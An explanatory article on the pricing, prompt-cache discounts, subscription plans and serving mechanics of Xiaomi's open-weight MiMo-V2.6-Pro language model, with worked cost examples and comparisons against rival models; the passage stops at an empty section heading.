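# Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro: API Pricing, Inference Speed and License

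## What is MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and how is access to it sold?

MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a large language model from Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of smartphones, household electronics and electric cars. Xiaomi released it on 21 September 2026 in the United States, which was early on 22 September in Beijing, so news reports carry both dates. The company sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send text to Xiaomi's servers and receive the model's replies for a fee. Xiaomi also published the model's weights, or parameters, which are the roughly one trillion numbers that were adjusted in training and determine what the model writes. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Pro is therefore called an open-weight model, a term that applies whether or not the developer also publishes its training data and code.

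Pro is the flagship of a small family of models. MiMo-V2.6-Flash is a smaller model for customers with large amounts of routine work, at about a third of Pro's price. MiMo-V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed is a version of Pro that Xiaomi says generates text up to 20 times as fast. Dotson (2026), in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, gave its launch price as ten times Pro's. The family also includes a 9-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, Alibaba's open model family.

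Xiaomi appears to sell UltraSpeed only as a service. At launch, Xiaomi MiMo's Hugging Face collection, *MiMo-V2.6*, offered weights for Pro, Flash and the 9-billion-parameter model, but not for UltraSpeed. The names of the Pro and Flash files end in "RL", for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training that Xiaomi enlarged for this release.

### The launch figures

Most of the numbers in circulation about Pro come from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm independent of Xiaomi. It runs its own tests on models from many developers and publishes the results beside their prices and speeds. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave these figures:

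| | At launch, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Input price | $0.435 per million tokens |
| Output price | $0.87 per million tokens |
| Cache discount | 99% |
| Output speed | 51.3 tokens per second |
| Parameters | 1.0 trillion, 42 billion active per token |
| Context window | 1 million tokens |
| Accepts | text, images, speech, video |
| Produces | text |
| License | MIT |

The prices are Xiaomi's own rates, and other launch reports give the same ones. The speed is a measurement and is much less settled. On launch day, Franzen (2026), in *Better than DeepSeek*, attributed a figure of roughly 134 tokens per second to the same firm. The MIT license is a short, permissive software license that allows commercial use.

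These prices drew attention because Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, including office work, programming and scientific questions. That was the highest score of any open-weight model at the time, and the median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters was 18. Xiaomi's own comparison, reported in TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026), put two other Chinese open models close behind, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, and the best closed models ahead at 53. But two of the closed models that scored higher, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Dotson.

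The score depends on when it was measured, because Artificial Analysis revises the index, and several of the ten tests were new or updated when Pro came out. An earlier Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2-Pro, scored 49 in March 2026, almost certainly because the index was easier then, not because the model was better. On 20 October, Xiaomi was still advertising Pro as first among open models, according to *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home).

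### Tokens and the bill

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "hydroelectricity" is probably several. Pro's context window, the most text it can take into account at one time, is a million tokens. Artificial Analysis equates this with about 1,500 A4 pages. That is about 670 tokens a page.

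Xiaomi charges one rate for input tokens, which the customer sends, and another for output tokens, which the model generates. At the launch prices, sending Pro a 10,000-token document (about 15 pages) costs $0.00435 and getting back a 1,000-token summary costs $0.00087, for a total of roughly half a cent.

That sum leaves out reasoning tokens. Pro is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate working before it answers, and those tokens count as output even though the customer may have no use for them. If the summary takes 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the output comes to 5,000 tokens, the output charge rises fivefold to $0.00435, and the request costs $0.0087. Two models with identical price lists can therefore produce quite different bills for the same job if one generates more tokens than the other.

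### What happens to a request on the server

The server processes a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes many of the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. During decode, it generates the output step by step because each new token depends on the ones before it. In the example, prefill processes 10,000 tokens in a few large batches, while decode generates 5,000 tokens in sequence. At 51.3 tokens per second, decode takes about 97 seconds, with the first 78 spent on reasoning.

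Decode would be far slower without the KV cache. For every token it processes, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to take earlier text into account when processing later tokens. The server keeps these in memory so that it does not have to reprocess the previous 10,000 tokens to write the 10,001st. The cache grows with the length of the text and can take up a very large amount of memory at a million tokens.

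A provider can also keep the stored keys and values after sending the answer. If the customer then asks a second question about the same document, the software sends the whole document again, but the server can reuse its earlier work instead of repeating the prefill. The reused text is called cached input. Xiaomi MiMo's *pay as you go*, the company's price list, sets a lower rate for it if the new prompt begins with text the server already holds. With a 99% discount, the 10,000-token document that cost $0.00435 the first time costs about $0.00004 the second. Software agents, programs in which a model works through a long task in many steps, resend their growing history at nearly every step, so most of what they send can qualify for the lower rate.

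Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model uses 42 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters, or about 4%, to process each token. The arithmetic per token is therefore closer to that of a 42-billion-parameter model, but the server still has to keep all the experts available because the next token may need different ones. The usual figure for Pro's total is 1.02 trillion parameters. Xiaomi MiMo's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, the description released with the previous model's weights, gives that figure and the same 42 billion active parameters. The 1.02 trillion figure is consistent with the rounded 1.0 trillion that Artificial Analysis lists for the new model.

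Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 1.02 trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes. At 8 bits (FP8) they take up about 1 terabyte, and at 4 bits (FP4) about half a terabyte, so the model needs fewer chips and moves less data for every token. Quantization also reduces precision. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and such coarse rounding may make a model's answers somewhat worse.

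Quantization probably also explains why Pro's Hugging Face entry gave its size as 524 billion parameters, about half the usual figure. Two 4-bit parameters fit into one byte, so a counter that tallies bytes would count each pair as one parameter.

### Xiaomi's API, another company's server, or one's own

The simplest way to use Pro is to buy it from Xiaomi. Xiaomi's standard option is pay-as-you-go, priced per million tokens in yuan inside China (¥3 for input, ¥6 for output) and in dollars elsewhere. Xiaomi also sells subscription plans with a token quota and offers the model inside its own products, such as the programming agent MiMo Code. One of the subscription plans is also named "Pro". TecStudio's *Xiaomi MiMo libera modelo UltraSpeed para assinantes Pro e Max* (2026) was referring to the plans when it reported in November that UltraSpeed had opened temporarily to "Pro and Max" subscribers.

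Because the weights are public, other companies can also host the model and sell access to it. Franzen pointed out that Xiaomi's API is awkward for organizations that restrict the use of servers in China, and a host elsewhere may avoid this problem. Pro and Flash were both available at launch through OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies through a single API.

Hosts that serve the same weights can differ in price, numerical precision and context window. *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, listed eight providers for Flash on 4 December 2026, including Xiaomi. Xiaomi charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, and hosts such as Cohere and DeepInfra charged the same. Featherless had the lowest list prices, at $0.063 and $0.20, and served an 8-bit version with the full context window. Darkbloom charged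 $0.10 for input, but its 4-bit version had a context window of only 66,000 tokens, too small for the long documents that are one of the model's attractions. Featherless charged more than Xiaomi for cached input, at $0.013 per million tokens against $0.003, so an agent that mostly resends old text could pay less for input at Xiaomi.

The remaining option is to download the weights and run them on owned or rented hardware. The user then pays Xiaomi nothing and has no per-token price, but pays for the machines whether they are busy or idle. The model needs substantial hardware. Dell's catalog on Hugging Face paired the previous Pro model, which has the same number of active parameters and about the same total, with the XE9780, a data-center server with Nvidia B300 chips. Users who run the model themselves can keep their data in-house, train the model further, and continue using it after Xiaomi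 has moved on to something else.

Customers did not have that choice with the earlier MiMo-V2-Pro. When that model went on sale in March, Xiaomi had not released the weights, and customers could get it only through Xiaomi's own API (Artificial Analysis, *MiMo-V2-Pro*, 2026).

### Whether V2.6-Pro is still the current model

Xiaomi retires models quickly. It withdrew MiMo-V2.5-Pro and MiMo-V2.5 from its API on 21 October 2026, a month after their successors appeared. TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026) reports that requests to the old names had already been going to V2.6-Pro and V2.6-Flash for a week by then, at unchanged prices. Customers who had built software on the text-only V2.5-Pro API therefore got a different model under the old name, while anyone running the downloaded weights was unaffected.

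Within days of the V2.6 release, Fuli Luo, who leads the MiMo team, said that MiMo-V3 would have a new architecture built around a technique called HySparse2. TechNode's *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026) reported that, at a context of a million tokens, HySparse2 cuts prefill computation by a factor of 5.02 and the size of the KV cache by a factor of 4.5. Both add to a provider's costs on every long prompt, so V3 could well change what Xiaomi can charge. No outlet appears to have reported V3's release by early December 2026, and V2.6-Pro still seems to be Xiaomi's flagship.

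## What does Xiaomi charge, and how did the price get there?

At the start of December 2026, Pro cost the same as on its release day. The figures below come from Xiaomi's price list, *API Pricing* (2026), last updated on 18 November.

| Per million tokens | Uncached input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $0.435 / ¥3.00 | $0.0036 / ¥0.025 | $0.87 / ¥6.00 |
| Pro, batch | $0.2175 / ¥1.50 | $0.0018 / ¥0.0125 | $0.435 / ¥3.00 |
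| Flash | $0.14 / ¥1.00 | $0.0028 / ¥0.02 | $0.28 / ¥2.00 |
| Flash, batch | $0.07 / ¥0.50 | $0.0014 / ¥0.01 | $0.14 / ¥1.00 |

Xiaomi had not changed its price for Flash by 4 December, according to *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed*, and there is no sign of a change for Pro either. Batch rates, for bulk jobs that a customer can wait for, are half the normal rates. UltraSpeed still costs ten times as much as Pro and has no batch rate.

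The "99% cache discount" in the launch reports applies to Pro, whose cached input tokens cost 99.2% less than uncached ones. Flash's discount is 98%. The price gap between the two models is therefore much narrower for cached input than for uncached input, and switching from Pro to Flash saves only about a fifth on cached tokens.

The list has no separate rates for images, audio or video sent to Pro or Flash, so Xiaomi presumably converts them into input tokens and charges the ordinary input price. Long prompts carry no surcharge. Writing text into the cache is free "for a limited time", and the list has no fee for storing it there.

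Xiaomi charges extra for web search. Customers outside China pay $5 per thousand searches, so each search costs as much as about 11,500 uncached input tokens on Pro. For an agent that searches constantly, search could easily cost more than the model. Customers in China pay ¥16 per thousand, less than half as much at the exchange rate implied by the token prices (about 6.9 yuan to the dollar). Speech recognition is a separate model, billed at $0.074 per hour of audio, and speech synthesis is free for now.

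### From V2-Pro to V2.6-Pro

Xiaomi has changed the price of its flagship only once, between model releases, since March 2026. The first model in the line, MiMo-V2-Pro, launched on 18 March at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 256K tokens, and $2 and $6 for longer prompts. Xiaomi advertised this as a fifth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

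MiMo-V2.5-Pro followed on 23 April, according to Xiaomi's *Model Release*. Its launch price was again $1 and $3 for prompts up to 256K (ProPakistani, 2026). An earlier version of Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), dated 22 May, lists both models at the same price, with the same doubling for long prompts. It also lists the old price of cached input, $0.20 per million tokens or $0.40 for long prompts, which launch reports tended to leave out.

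The cut took effect at midnight Beijing time on 27 May, less than five weeks after V2.5-Pro's release. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) described the reduction as permanent and "up to 99%", and ended separate pricing for short and long prompts. Other Chinese companies were cutting prices at about the same time. In June, *技术突破驱动成本下降 多款国产大模型宣布降价* (2026), in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Daily (证券日报), named DeepSeek and Tencent Cloud alongside Xiaomi and put several of the reductions above 90%.

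How much cheaper Pro became depends on the kind of token and the length of the prompt:

| V2.5-Pro, per million tokens | Old price, up to 256K | Old price, above 256K | New price, any length | Cut, up to 256K | Cut, above 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.435 | 56.5% | 78.3% |
| Output | $3.00 | $6.00 | $0.87 | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.0036 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

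Only the price of cached input in long prompts fell by 99%. The smaller V2.5 model's largest reduction, also on cached input in long prompts, was about 98%. The announcement's figure is accurate, but it describes the most favorable of six cases. For short, uncached prompts, the input price fell by a little more than half.

Writing about Pro uses two different 99% figures, which are easily confused. The one from May is the cut in the price of a cached token, from its old price to its new one. The other is the cache discount, which is how much less a cached token costs than an uncached one on the same day. Before the cut, that discount was 80%.

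The earlier example, with a 10,000-token document and 5,000 tokens of output, most of them reasoning, would have cost 2.5 cents before 27 May. Since then it has cost 0.87 cents, a fall of 65%. With a 500,000-token prompt and the same output, the cost drops from $1.03 to $0.22. If the customer resends that prompt while it is still cached, the input costs less than 0.2 cents, down from 20 cents.

The cut applied only to the V2.5 series. V2-Pro kept its old rates under Xiaomi's *Subscription Instructions*, which took effect the same day. On 1 June, Xiaomi began sending V2-Pro requests to V2.5-Pro and billing them at V2.5-Pro's price.

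Xiaomi kept the reduced price for V2.6-Pro in September. In June, IT之家's *小米发布MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed模式，3倍价格10倍输出体验* (2026) gave V2.5-Pro's rates as ¥0.025 for cached input, ¥3 for uncached input and ¥6 for output, the same as on the current list. By early December, the price had therefore been stable for six months, despite the change of model.

Reports of the V2.6 launch also claimed a larger price gap than the "one-fifth" of March. According to IT之家's *小米MiMo-V2.5-Pro模型今日下线，替换为V2.6-Pro后将支持多模态理解* (2026), the new series costs between 1/20 and 1/60 as much as foreign models of equal intelligence. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fit that range, since they cost 23 times as much as Pro for input tokens and 57 times as much for output tokens. But both scored higher than Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, so calling them equal in intelligence is generous to Pro.

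### The Token Plan

Xiaomi's subscription, the Token Plan, is meant for individual programmers. Customers pay a fixed monthly fee for a quota of credits, which each model in the plan uses at its own rate. Xiaomi's *Individual Subscription* lists Pro's rates as 300 credits per uncached input token, 2.5 per cached input token and 600 per output token. Flash's rates are 100, 2 and 200, respectively.

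These numbers are the yuan price list multiplied by 100. A hundred million credits therefore buy what ¥1 buys at the ordinary rates, and it is possible to work out what each plan is worth:

| Plan | Monthly price | Monthly credits | Equivalent in uncached Pro input | Pay-as-you-go price of the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $6 / ¥39 | 4.1 billion | 13.7 million tokens | $5.95 / ¥41 |
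| Standard | $16 / ¥99 | 11 billion | 36.7 million tokens | $15.95 / ¥110 |
| Pro | $50 / ¥329 | 38 billion | 126.7 million tokens | $55.10 / ¥380 |
| Max | $100 / ¥659 | 82 billion | 273.3 million tokens | $118.90 / ¥820 |

At the normal monthly price in dollars, the Lite and Standard plans save nothing compared with paying per token, even if the customer uses every credit. Pro saves 9% and Max saves 16%. In China, the savings range from 5% for Lite to 20% for Max. These are upper limits, because Xiaomi does not refund unused credits. A Max subscriber paying in dollars has to use at least 84% of the quota before the plan becomes cheaper than paying per token.

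Xiaomi takes 12% off a customer's first purchase, or 12% off an annual subscription, which brings Lite down to $5.28 a month and Max to $88. It also deducts 20% fewer credits between midnight and 8 a.m. Beijing time, which in New York in winter is 11 a.m. to 7 p.m., most of the working day. A developer there who bought Max for a year and used the whole quota during those hours would pay about 41% less than the pay-as-you-go price, which has no off-peak rate.

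Xiaomi's *Feature Updates* dates the plan's launch to 3 April, when it was a much better bargain. Lite also cost $6 then and came with 60 million credits. For prompts up to 256K, Xiaomi deducted two credits per V2-Pro token, whether input, output or cached, so the credits covered 30 million tokens at $0.20 per million. The ordinary price was then $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

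In May, Xiaomi replaced the flat rate with the current rates and announced that subscribers could now use five to eight times as much. The actual change depends on how many of their tokens are cached input. Lite's new quota covers 1.64 billion cached input tokens, 13.7 million uncached input tokens or 6.8 million output tokens. The uncached figure is less than half what it was before. If 95% of a coding agent's tokens are cached input, 4.5% are uncached input and 0.5% are output, the quota lasts for about 217 million tokens, roughly seven times the old figure and within Xiaomi's range. Subscribers who mostly send new text or ask for long answers can use less than before.

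Xiaomi allows the plan only in programming tools such as OpenCode, OpenClaw and Claude Code. It forbids subscribers to use their quota for automated scripts or as the back end of their own applications, and it may suspend the subscription or block the access key of anyone who does. A company that wants to build Pro into a product has to pay per token.

Individual developers who work with a coding agent for hours every day gain most, especially on the two larger plans. For lighter users, the main attraction is probably the spending limit. When the credits run out, the service stops and Xiaomi does not charge the customer's pay-as-you-go balance. In its FAQ, *Token Plan*, Xiaomi promises to warn subscribers by text and email when they have used 50%, 90% and 100% of their quota. The larger plans also include the temporary access to UltraSpeed, which began on 19 November according to IT之家's *小米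 MiMo：Token Plan 的 Pro / Max 套餐限时支持 UltraSpeed 超高速推理模型* (2026).

### What happened to customers who had chosen V2.5-Pro

Software normally includes the model's name in each API request. Developers often keep that name fixed because a prompt tuned and tested on one model may behave differently on another. With Xiaomi's API, a fixed name protected them from a change of model only briefly.

Xiaomi MiMo announced on 9 October 2026 that it would retire V2.5-Pro. At 18:00 Beijing time on 14 October, it began routing requests for "mimo-v2.5-pro" to V2.6-Pro, which had been available for three weeks. At 10:00 on 21 October it withdrew the old name, and software that still used it received an error message. Customers who waited for the announcement to test the new model had five days before the switch.

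Software kept running during the week of rerouting, so a developer who missed the notice might not have realized that anything had changed. According to Xiaomi's *Model Deprecation*, V2.6-Pro accepts all of its predecessor's settings, but in reasoning mode it ignores custom values for temperature and top_p, which control how random the choice of each token is. A customer who had lowered the temperature to get more predictable answers could no longer do so in that mode.

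Xiaomi moved users of the smaller V2.5 to Flash, which could raise their bills because its default output limit is higher. If a request sets no length limit, Flash can generate up to 131,072 tokens, whereas V2.5 stopped at 32,768. The maximum output cost of such a request therefore rose from about 0.9 cents to 3.7 cents. The increase is trivial for a single request but matters more for software that sends thousands of them unattended.

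Xiaomi bills a rerouted request at the new model's price. This made no difference in October, because the V2.5 and V2.6 prices were identical. But it changed prices for users of the older MiMo-V2-Flash when Xiaomi retired that model and began sending its requests to V2.5 on 18 June. Uncached input rose 40% for those customers, from $0.10 to $0.14 per million tokens, although output became slightly cheaper and cached input much cheaper.

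## How much does the 99% cache discount save?

The cache discount can cut the cost of a long agent run by about 94%, but it saves nothing on a single question about a new document. The saving depends on how much of each prompt repeats an earlier one, and on whether Xiaomi's servers still have that repeated text cached.

### How prompt caching works

Suppose a customer sends a 20,000-token prompt, and the server keeps the KV cache after answering. The customer's next prompt repeats those 20,000 tokens and adds 3,000 new ones at the end. The server compares the two prompts token by token from the beginning and finds that the first 20,000 match. It loads the cache for those tokens, runs prefill only on the 3,000 new ones, and caches those results too, so a third prompt can reuse all 23,000. Xiaomi charges the cached rate for the first 20,000 tokens and the full rate for the other 3,000.

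The comparison stops at the first difference. If the prompts first differ at token 501, the server can reuse 500 tokens but must process the other 22,500 again, even if all the later text is identical. This is because a token's keys and values depend on the text before it. The word "bank" produces different numbers after a paragraph about rivers than after one about loans. Later text has no effect on earlier tokens, so adding to the end of a prompt leaves the stored results valid.

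With Xiaomi's models, a prompt that repeats earlier text can still miss part of the cache. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026), by Xiaomi's MiMo Team, describes the servers behind V2.5-Pro. In 60 of that model's 70 layers, the model processes each token using only a window of 128 tokens, and the server deletes most of the older keys and values for those layers to keep the cache small. To resume from token 20,000, the server needs the keys and values for the 128 tokens before it. If it has deleted them, it can reuse only a shorter stretch of the prompt and has to recompute the rest. This is most likely when a new prompt branches off from the middle of an old one. Xiaomi keeps extra keys and values at fixed positions in short and medium-length prompts, which helps when many users share the same opening instructions. V2.6-Pro probably works similarly.

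### The bill for a 50-call agent run

With token counts in millions, the price of any job on Pro is:

cost = uncached input × $0.435 + cached input × $0.0036 + output × $0.87

An agent fixing a bug might call the model 50 times. The first call sends 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and source code. Each call adds 3,000 tokens to the history: 1,000 that the model wrote and 2,000 that its tools returned, such as file contents or test results. The second call therefore sends 23,000 tokens, and the fiftieth sends 167,000.

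The agent's software has to resend this history. Xiaomi's API accepts OpenAI's Responses format, among others, but does not support the format's field for continuing from an earlier response, according to Xiaomi's *OpenAI Responses API Compatibility*.

Across the 50 calls, the agent sends 4.675 million input tokens. Only 167,000 are new, and the other 4.508 million repeat the previous call's prompt. The model outputs 50,000 tokens.

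| | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $2.034 | $0 | $0.044 | $2.08 |
| Half of the possible hits | $1.053 | $0.008 | $0.044 | $1.10 |
| 93% of all input cached | $0.142 | $0.016 | $0.044 | $0.20 |
| Every possible hit | $0.073 | $0.016 | $0.044 | $0.13 |

In the best case, the 4.5 million cached tokens cost less than two cents in total. The 167,000 uncached input tokens cost more than four times as much, and output accounts for a third of the bill. Once caching works, most of the cost comes from uncached input and output, so a further cut in the cached rate would save little.

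If half the cache hits become misses, however, the run loses half the saving and costs more than eight times the minimum. Each percentage point of input that goes from cached to uncached adds about two cents.

The MiMo Team measured the 93% average in the table on Xiaomi's own servers, for customers using good agent software. Heavy users reached 95% or more. These figures are probably shares of input tokens, in which case the run would cost $0.20 at 93% and $0.16 at 95%. The highest possible rate for this run is 96.4%.

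The table assumes that the server reprocesses the model's own 1,000 tokens when they first come back as input. If the server can reuse the keys and values from decode, the best-case cost falls by another two cents.

Short runs save less because a larger share of their input is new. If the same agent finished after five calls, caching would cut its bill by 69%, from 6.1 cents to 1.9 cents. UltraSpeed costs ten times as much, so the 50-call run would cost between $1.32 and $20.77.

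### When the discount saves nothing

Suppose a lawyer sends Pro a 300-page contract, about 200,000 tokens, and asks one question about it. The contract costs 8.7 cents as input, and a 2,000-token answer costs 0.2 cents. The discount doesn't apply because the server has never processed this text before.

For a second question, the same 300 pages cost 0.07 cents if the contract comes before the question in the prompt. If the question comes first, the two prompts differ almost from the first word, and the contract costs 8.7 cents again.

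Many ordinary uses are closer to the first question than to the agent run. A program that translates articles or sorts incoming email sends mostly new text, and only its standing instructions repeat. The uncached price is the better basis for estimating such a program's cost, because the discount saves only a little.

### What destroys cache hits

Changing a detail near the start of the prompt raises the cost most. Many developers put the current time in the system prompt, the standing instructions that open a conversation. If the time includes seconds, every call differs from the last within the first few lines, and the 50-call run costs about $2.08 again. The system prompt recommended in Xiaomi's *First API Call* gives the date in its second sentence. That is harmless in a run that lasts an hour, but if the software updates the date at midnight, the next call is billed at full price for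 nearly the whole history. Developers can avoid this by putting the time in the newest message.

The list of tools can cause the same problem. Tool descriptions usually sit near the beginning of the prompt, so adding a tool halfway through a run, or sending the same tools in a different order, changes the prompt from that point on. Including every tool from the start is usually cheaper, because a 1,000-token description costs 0.04 cents on the first call and almost nothing afterwards.

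Agents also rewrite their own history, often by deleting old tool results to save tokens. At Pro's prices, this usually costs more than it saves. Suppose an agent deletes a 20,000-token file from a 100,000-token history, with 60,000 tokens after the file. The server has to process those 60,000 tokens again, which costs an extra 2.6 cents. The deletion saves 0.007 cents per call, so the agent would need about 360 more calls to break even. With a 90% discount, it would need only 27. There are still good reasons to shorten a history, such as staying within the context window or keeping irrelevant text from distracting the model.

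The same arithmetic applies to reasoning. Xiaomi recommends sending all of the model's earlier reasoning back to it when an agent uses tools over several calls. Resending 1,000 tokens of reasoning from the first call in the other 49 costs 0.06 cents if the cache works and 2.1 cents if it does not. If software sends the reasoning once and removes it later, the cache matches only up to the point of removal.

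Cached results also expire. When the cache fills up, Xiaomi's system gives priority to new requests and deletes results that customers haven't used recently. The MiMo Team notes that, with limited storage, a prompt reused hours later will often miss the cache. Xiaomi has since said, in its May price announcement, that it could cache nearly five times as many tokens as before. Even so, a programmer who leaves an agent overnight will probably pay full price for the first call in the morning. If that break came at the end of the 50-call run, the call would cost about seven cents, more than half the cost of the entire run with perfect caching.

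A request may also reach a server that does not hold the earlier results. Xiaomi's routing software scores each server higher the more of the prompt it already holds and lower the busier it is, so it may choose an idle server over one with a better match. The request can still hit the cache, because the servers also share a larger, slower one. But that shared cache holds only one copy of each entry, and the MiMo Team reports that the machines it runs on fail almost daily. After a sudden crash, the servers have to recompute whatever was lost.

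Changing hosts always means rebuilding the cache, because one company's servers cannot read another's. A service that spreads requests over several hosts to get the lowest list price could easily raise the bill for a long run. Switching from Pro to Flash partway through also requires a new cache, because the two models compute different keys and values. With 92,000 tokens of history, the first call to Flash costs about 1.3 cents for input that would have cost 0.03 cents on Pro.

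### Xiaomi's rules and the usage record

Caching on Xiaomi's API appears to be automatic, since the request format in Xiaomi's *OpenAI Chat Completions API 兼容*, last updated on 20 October 2026, has no setting for it. Neither that document nor Xiaomi's price list gives a minimum prompt length for caching or a lifetime for cached entries. Customers also cannot pay to keep an entry longer, so they have no guarantee of a cache hit.

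Each response includes a usage record that shows how much of the input was cached. In the Chat Completions format, `prompt_tokens` is the total number of input tokens, and `cached_tokens`, under `prompt_tokens_details`, is the number that hit the cache. Subtracting the second from the first gives the number of uncached input tokens. The Responses format has the same information under `input_tokens` and `input_tokens_details`.

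The record for the last call of the example run should show 167,000 prompt tokens, 164,000 of them cached, and 1,000 completion (output) tokens. That call costs 0.28 cents. With no cached tokens, it costs 7.4 cents, about 27 times as much, although the answer may look the same. Developers should therefore log the cached token count for every call. If it suddenly drops, the remaining count shows roughly where the prompt changed. A drop to 500, for example, suggests a change in the system prompt or the tool list.

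Xiaomi's API also accepts requests in Anthropic's format, which many coding agents use. The sample response in Xiaomi's *Anthropic API 兼容* (June 2026) shows only total input and output tokens. That sample is for V2.5-Pro, and the format may have changed since, but the two OpenAI formats are the safer choice for checking for cache hits.

### How other providers charge for caching

A 90% discount is more common. Mistral's *Prompt caching* lists cached tokens at 10% of the normal input price. Mistral also lets developers label related requests with a key, which makes a cache hit more likely but does not guarantee one.

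Some companies charge extra to store a prompt in the cache. In March 2026, Apidog's review of MiMo-V2-Pro gave Anthropic's prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 for reading from the cache and $3.75 for writing to it. Opus 4.6 had the same proportions. *Day 0 Support*, by Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer, listed the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.5 at $0.30 for input, $0.03 for reads and $0.375 for writes. At these prices, a customer who stores a prompt and never reuses it pays 25% more than without caching. Reusing it once is enough to save money, because one write and one read together cost 1.35 times the input price, while sending the text twice without caching costs 2 times the input price.

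To compare the discounts alone, the table below applies each set of terms to the 50-call run at Pro's prices for uncached input and output, assuming every possible cache hit occurs. It also includes Alibaba Cloud, which hosts V2.5-Pro at a list price of ¥7 per million input tokens and ¥1.40 per million cached ones.

| Terms | Cached input, as share of input price | Surcharge for cache writes | 50-call run at Pro's base prices |
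|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, V2.6-Pro | 0.8% | none for now | $0.13 |
| Mistral | 10% | none assumed | $0.31 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 10% | 25% | $0.33 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 25% | $0.33 |
| Alibaba Cloud, V2.5-Pro | 20% | none listed | $0.51 |

Raising the cache discount from 90% to 99% cuts the cost of the run by more than half. The write surcharge matters much less, since the agent writes each token only once. If Xiaomi replaced its free writes with the same 25% surcharge, the run would cost $0.15 instead of $0.13.

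Google offers automatic and explicit caching for its Gemini models. Automatic caching requires a minimum prompt length, which Google's *Firebase AI Logic 中的上下文缓存* puts at 4,096 tokens for Pro models and 1,024 for Flash models. With explicit caching, the developer creates a cache entry and chooses how long to keep it (one hour by default). Google charges for the entry by size and storage time and, in return, guarantees the discount, according to its *上下文缓存*. This could suit a company that consults the same manual at unpredictable intervals through the day, because an automatic cache might delete the manual between requests.

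Another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, cut the cached price of its V4-Pro model to ¥0.025 per million tokens on 22 May, five days before Xiaomi set the same price for V2.5-Pro.

The discount depends on the host, though, and does not come with the model's weights. DigitalOcean's *Release Note* (2026) lists V2.5-Pro among the models that DigitalOcean caches automatically. Doubleword, a host that specializes in batch jobs, lists cached input for V2.5-Pro at $0.01 per million tokens and also as 1% of its $0.44 input price. The two figures differ, probably because of rounding, but the 50-call run would cost between $0.14 and $0.16 either way. The same run would cost ¥8.53 at Alibaba Cloud's list prices, which include ¥21 per million output tokens. Xiaomi charges customers in China ¥0.91 for that run on the newer model.

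## What does a finished task cost, compared with rival models?

At launch, Pro cost an average of $0.13 per task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6, which both scored two points lower, cost $2.00 and $1.86, or about 15 and 14 times as much. The gap between Pro and Grok is much larger than their list prices alone would suggest, but smaller than Xiaomi's advertising suggests.

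### Why token prices are not enough

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same list prices, and they tied on the index in September. But Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Since the prices are equal, the difference must come from how many tokens each model used and how much of its input was cached.

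A model with a lower token price can still cost more per task. Anthropic's Sonnet models normally cost less per token than its Opus models, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 at its standard price costs more per task than Opus 4.8. At its highest reasoning setting, Sonnet 5 generated about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and took roughly three times as many turns. An agent resends its history at every turn, so extra turns add input tokens as well as output tokens.

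A smaller model can cost more per task than a larger one. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B* compares Xiaomi's previous flagship with an Alibaba model that has about a thirtieth as many parameters. The Alibaba model cost $0.48 per task and scored 18, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro cost $0.05 and scored 26.

The price of cached input can substantially affect what a task costs. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3*, Kimi K3 generated 161 million output tokens on the whole index at $15 per million, or about $2,415. Grok 4.6 generated 94 million at $6 per million, or $564. Kimi's output cost about 4.3 times as much as Grok's, but its total cost was only about 1.6 times as high, at $3,658 compared with $2,352. Input made up the rest, at about $1,240 for Kimi and $1,790 for Grok. Grok's uncached input is a third cheaper than Kimi's, but agents mostly send cached input, which costs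 $0.50 per million tokens with Grok and $0.30 with Kimi.

### How Artificial Analysis computes cost per task

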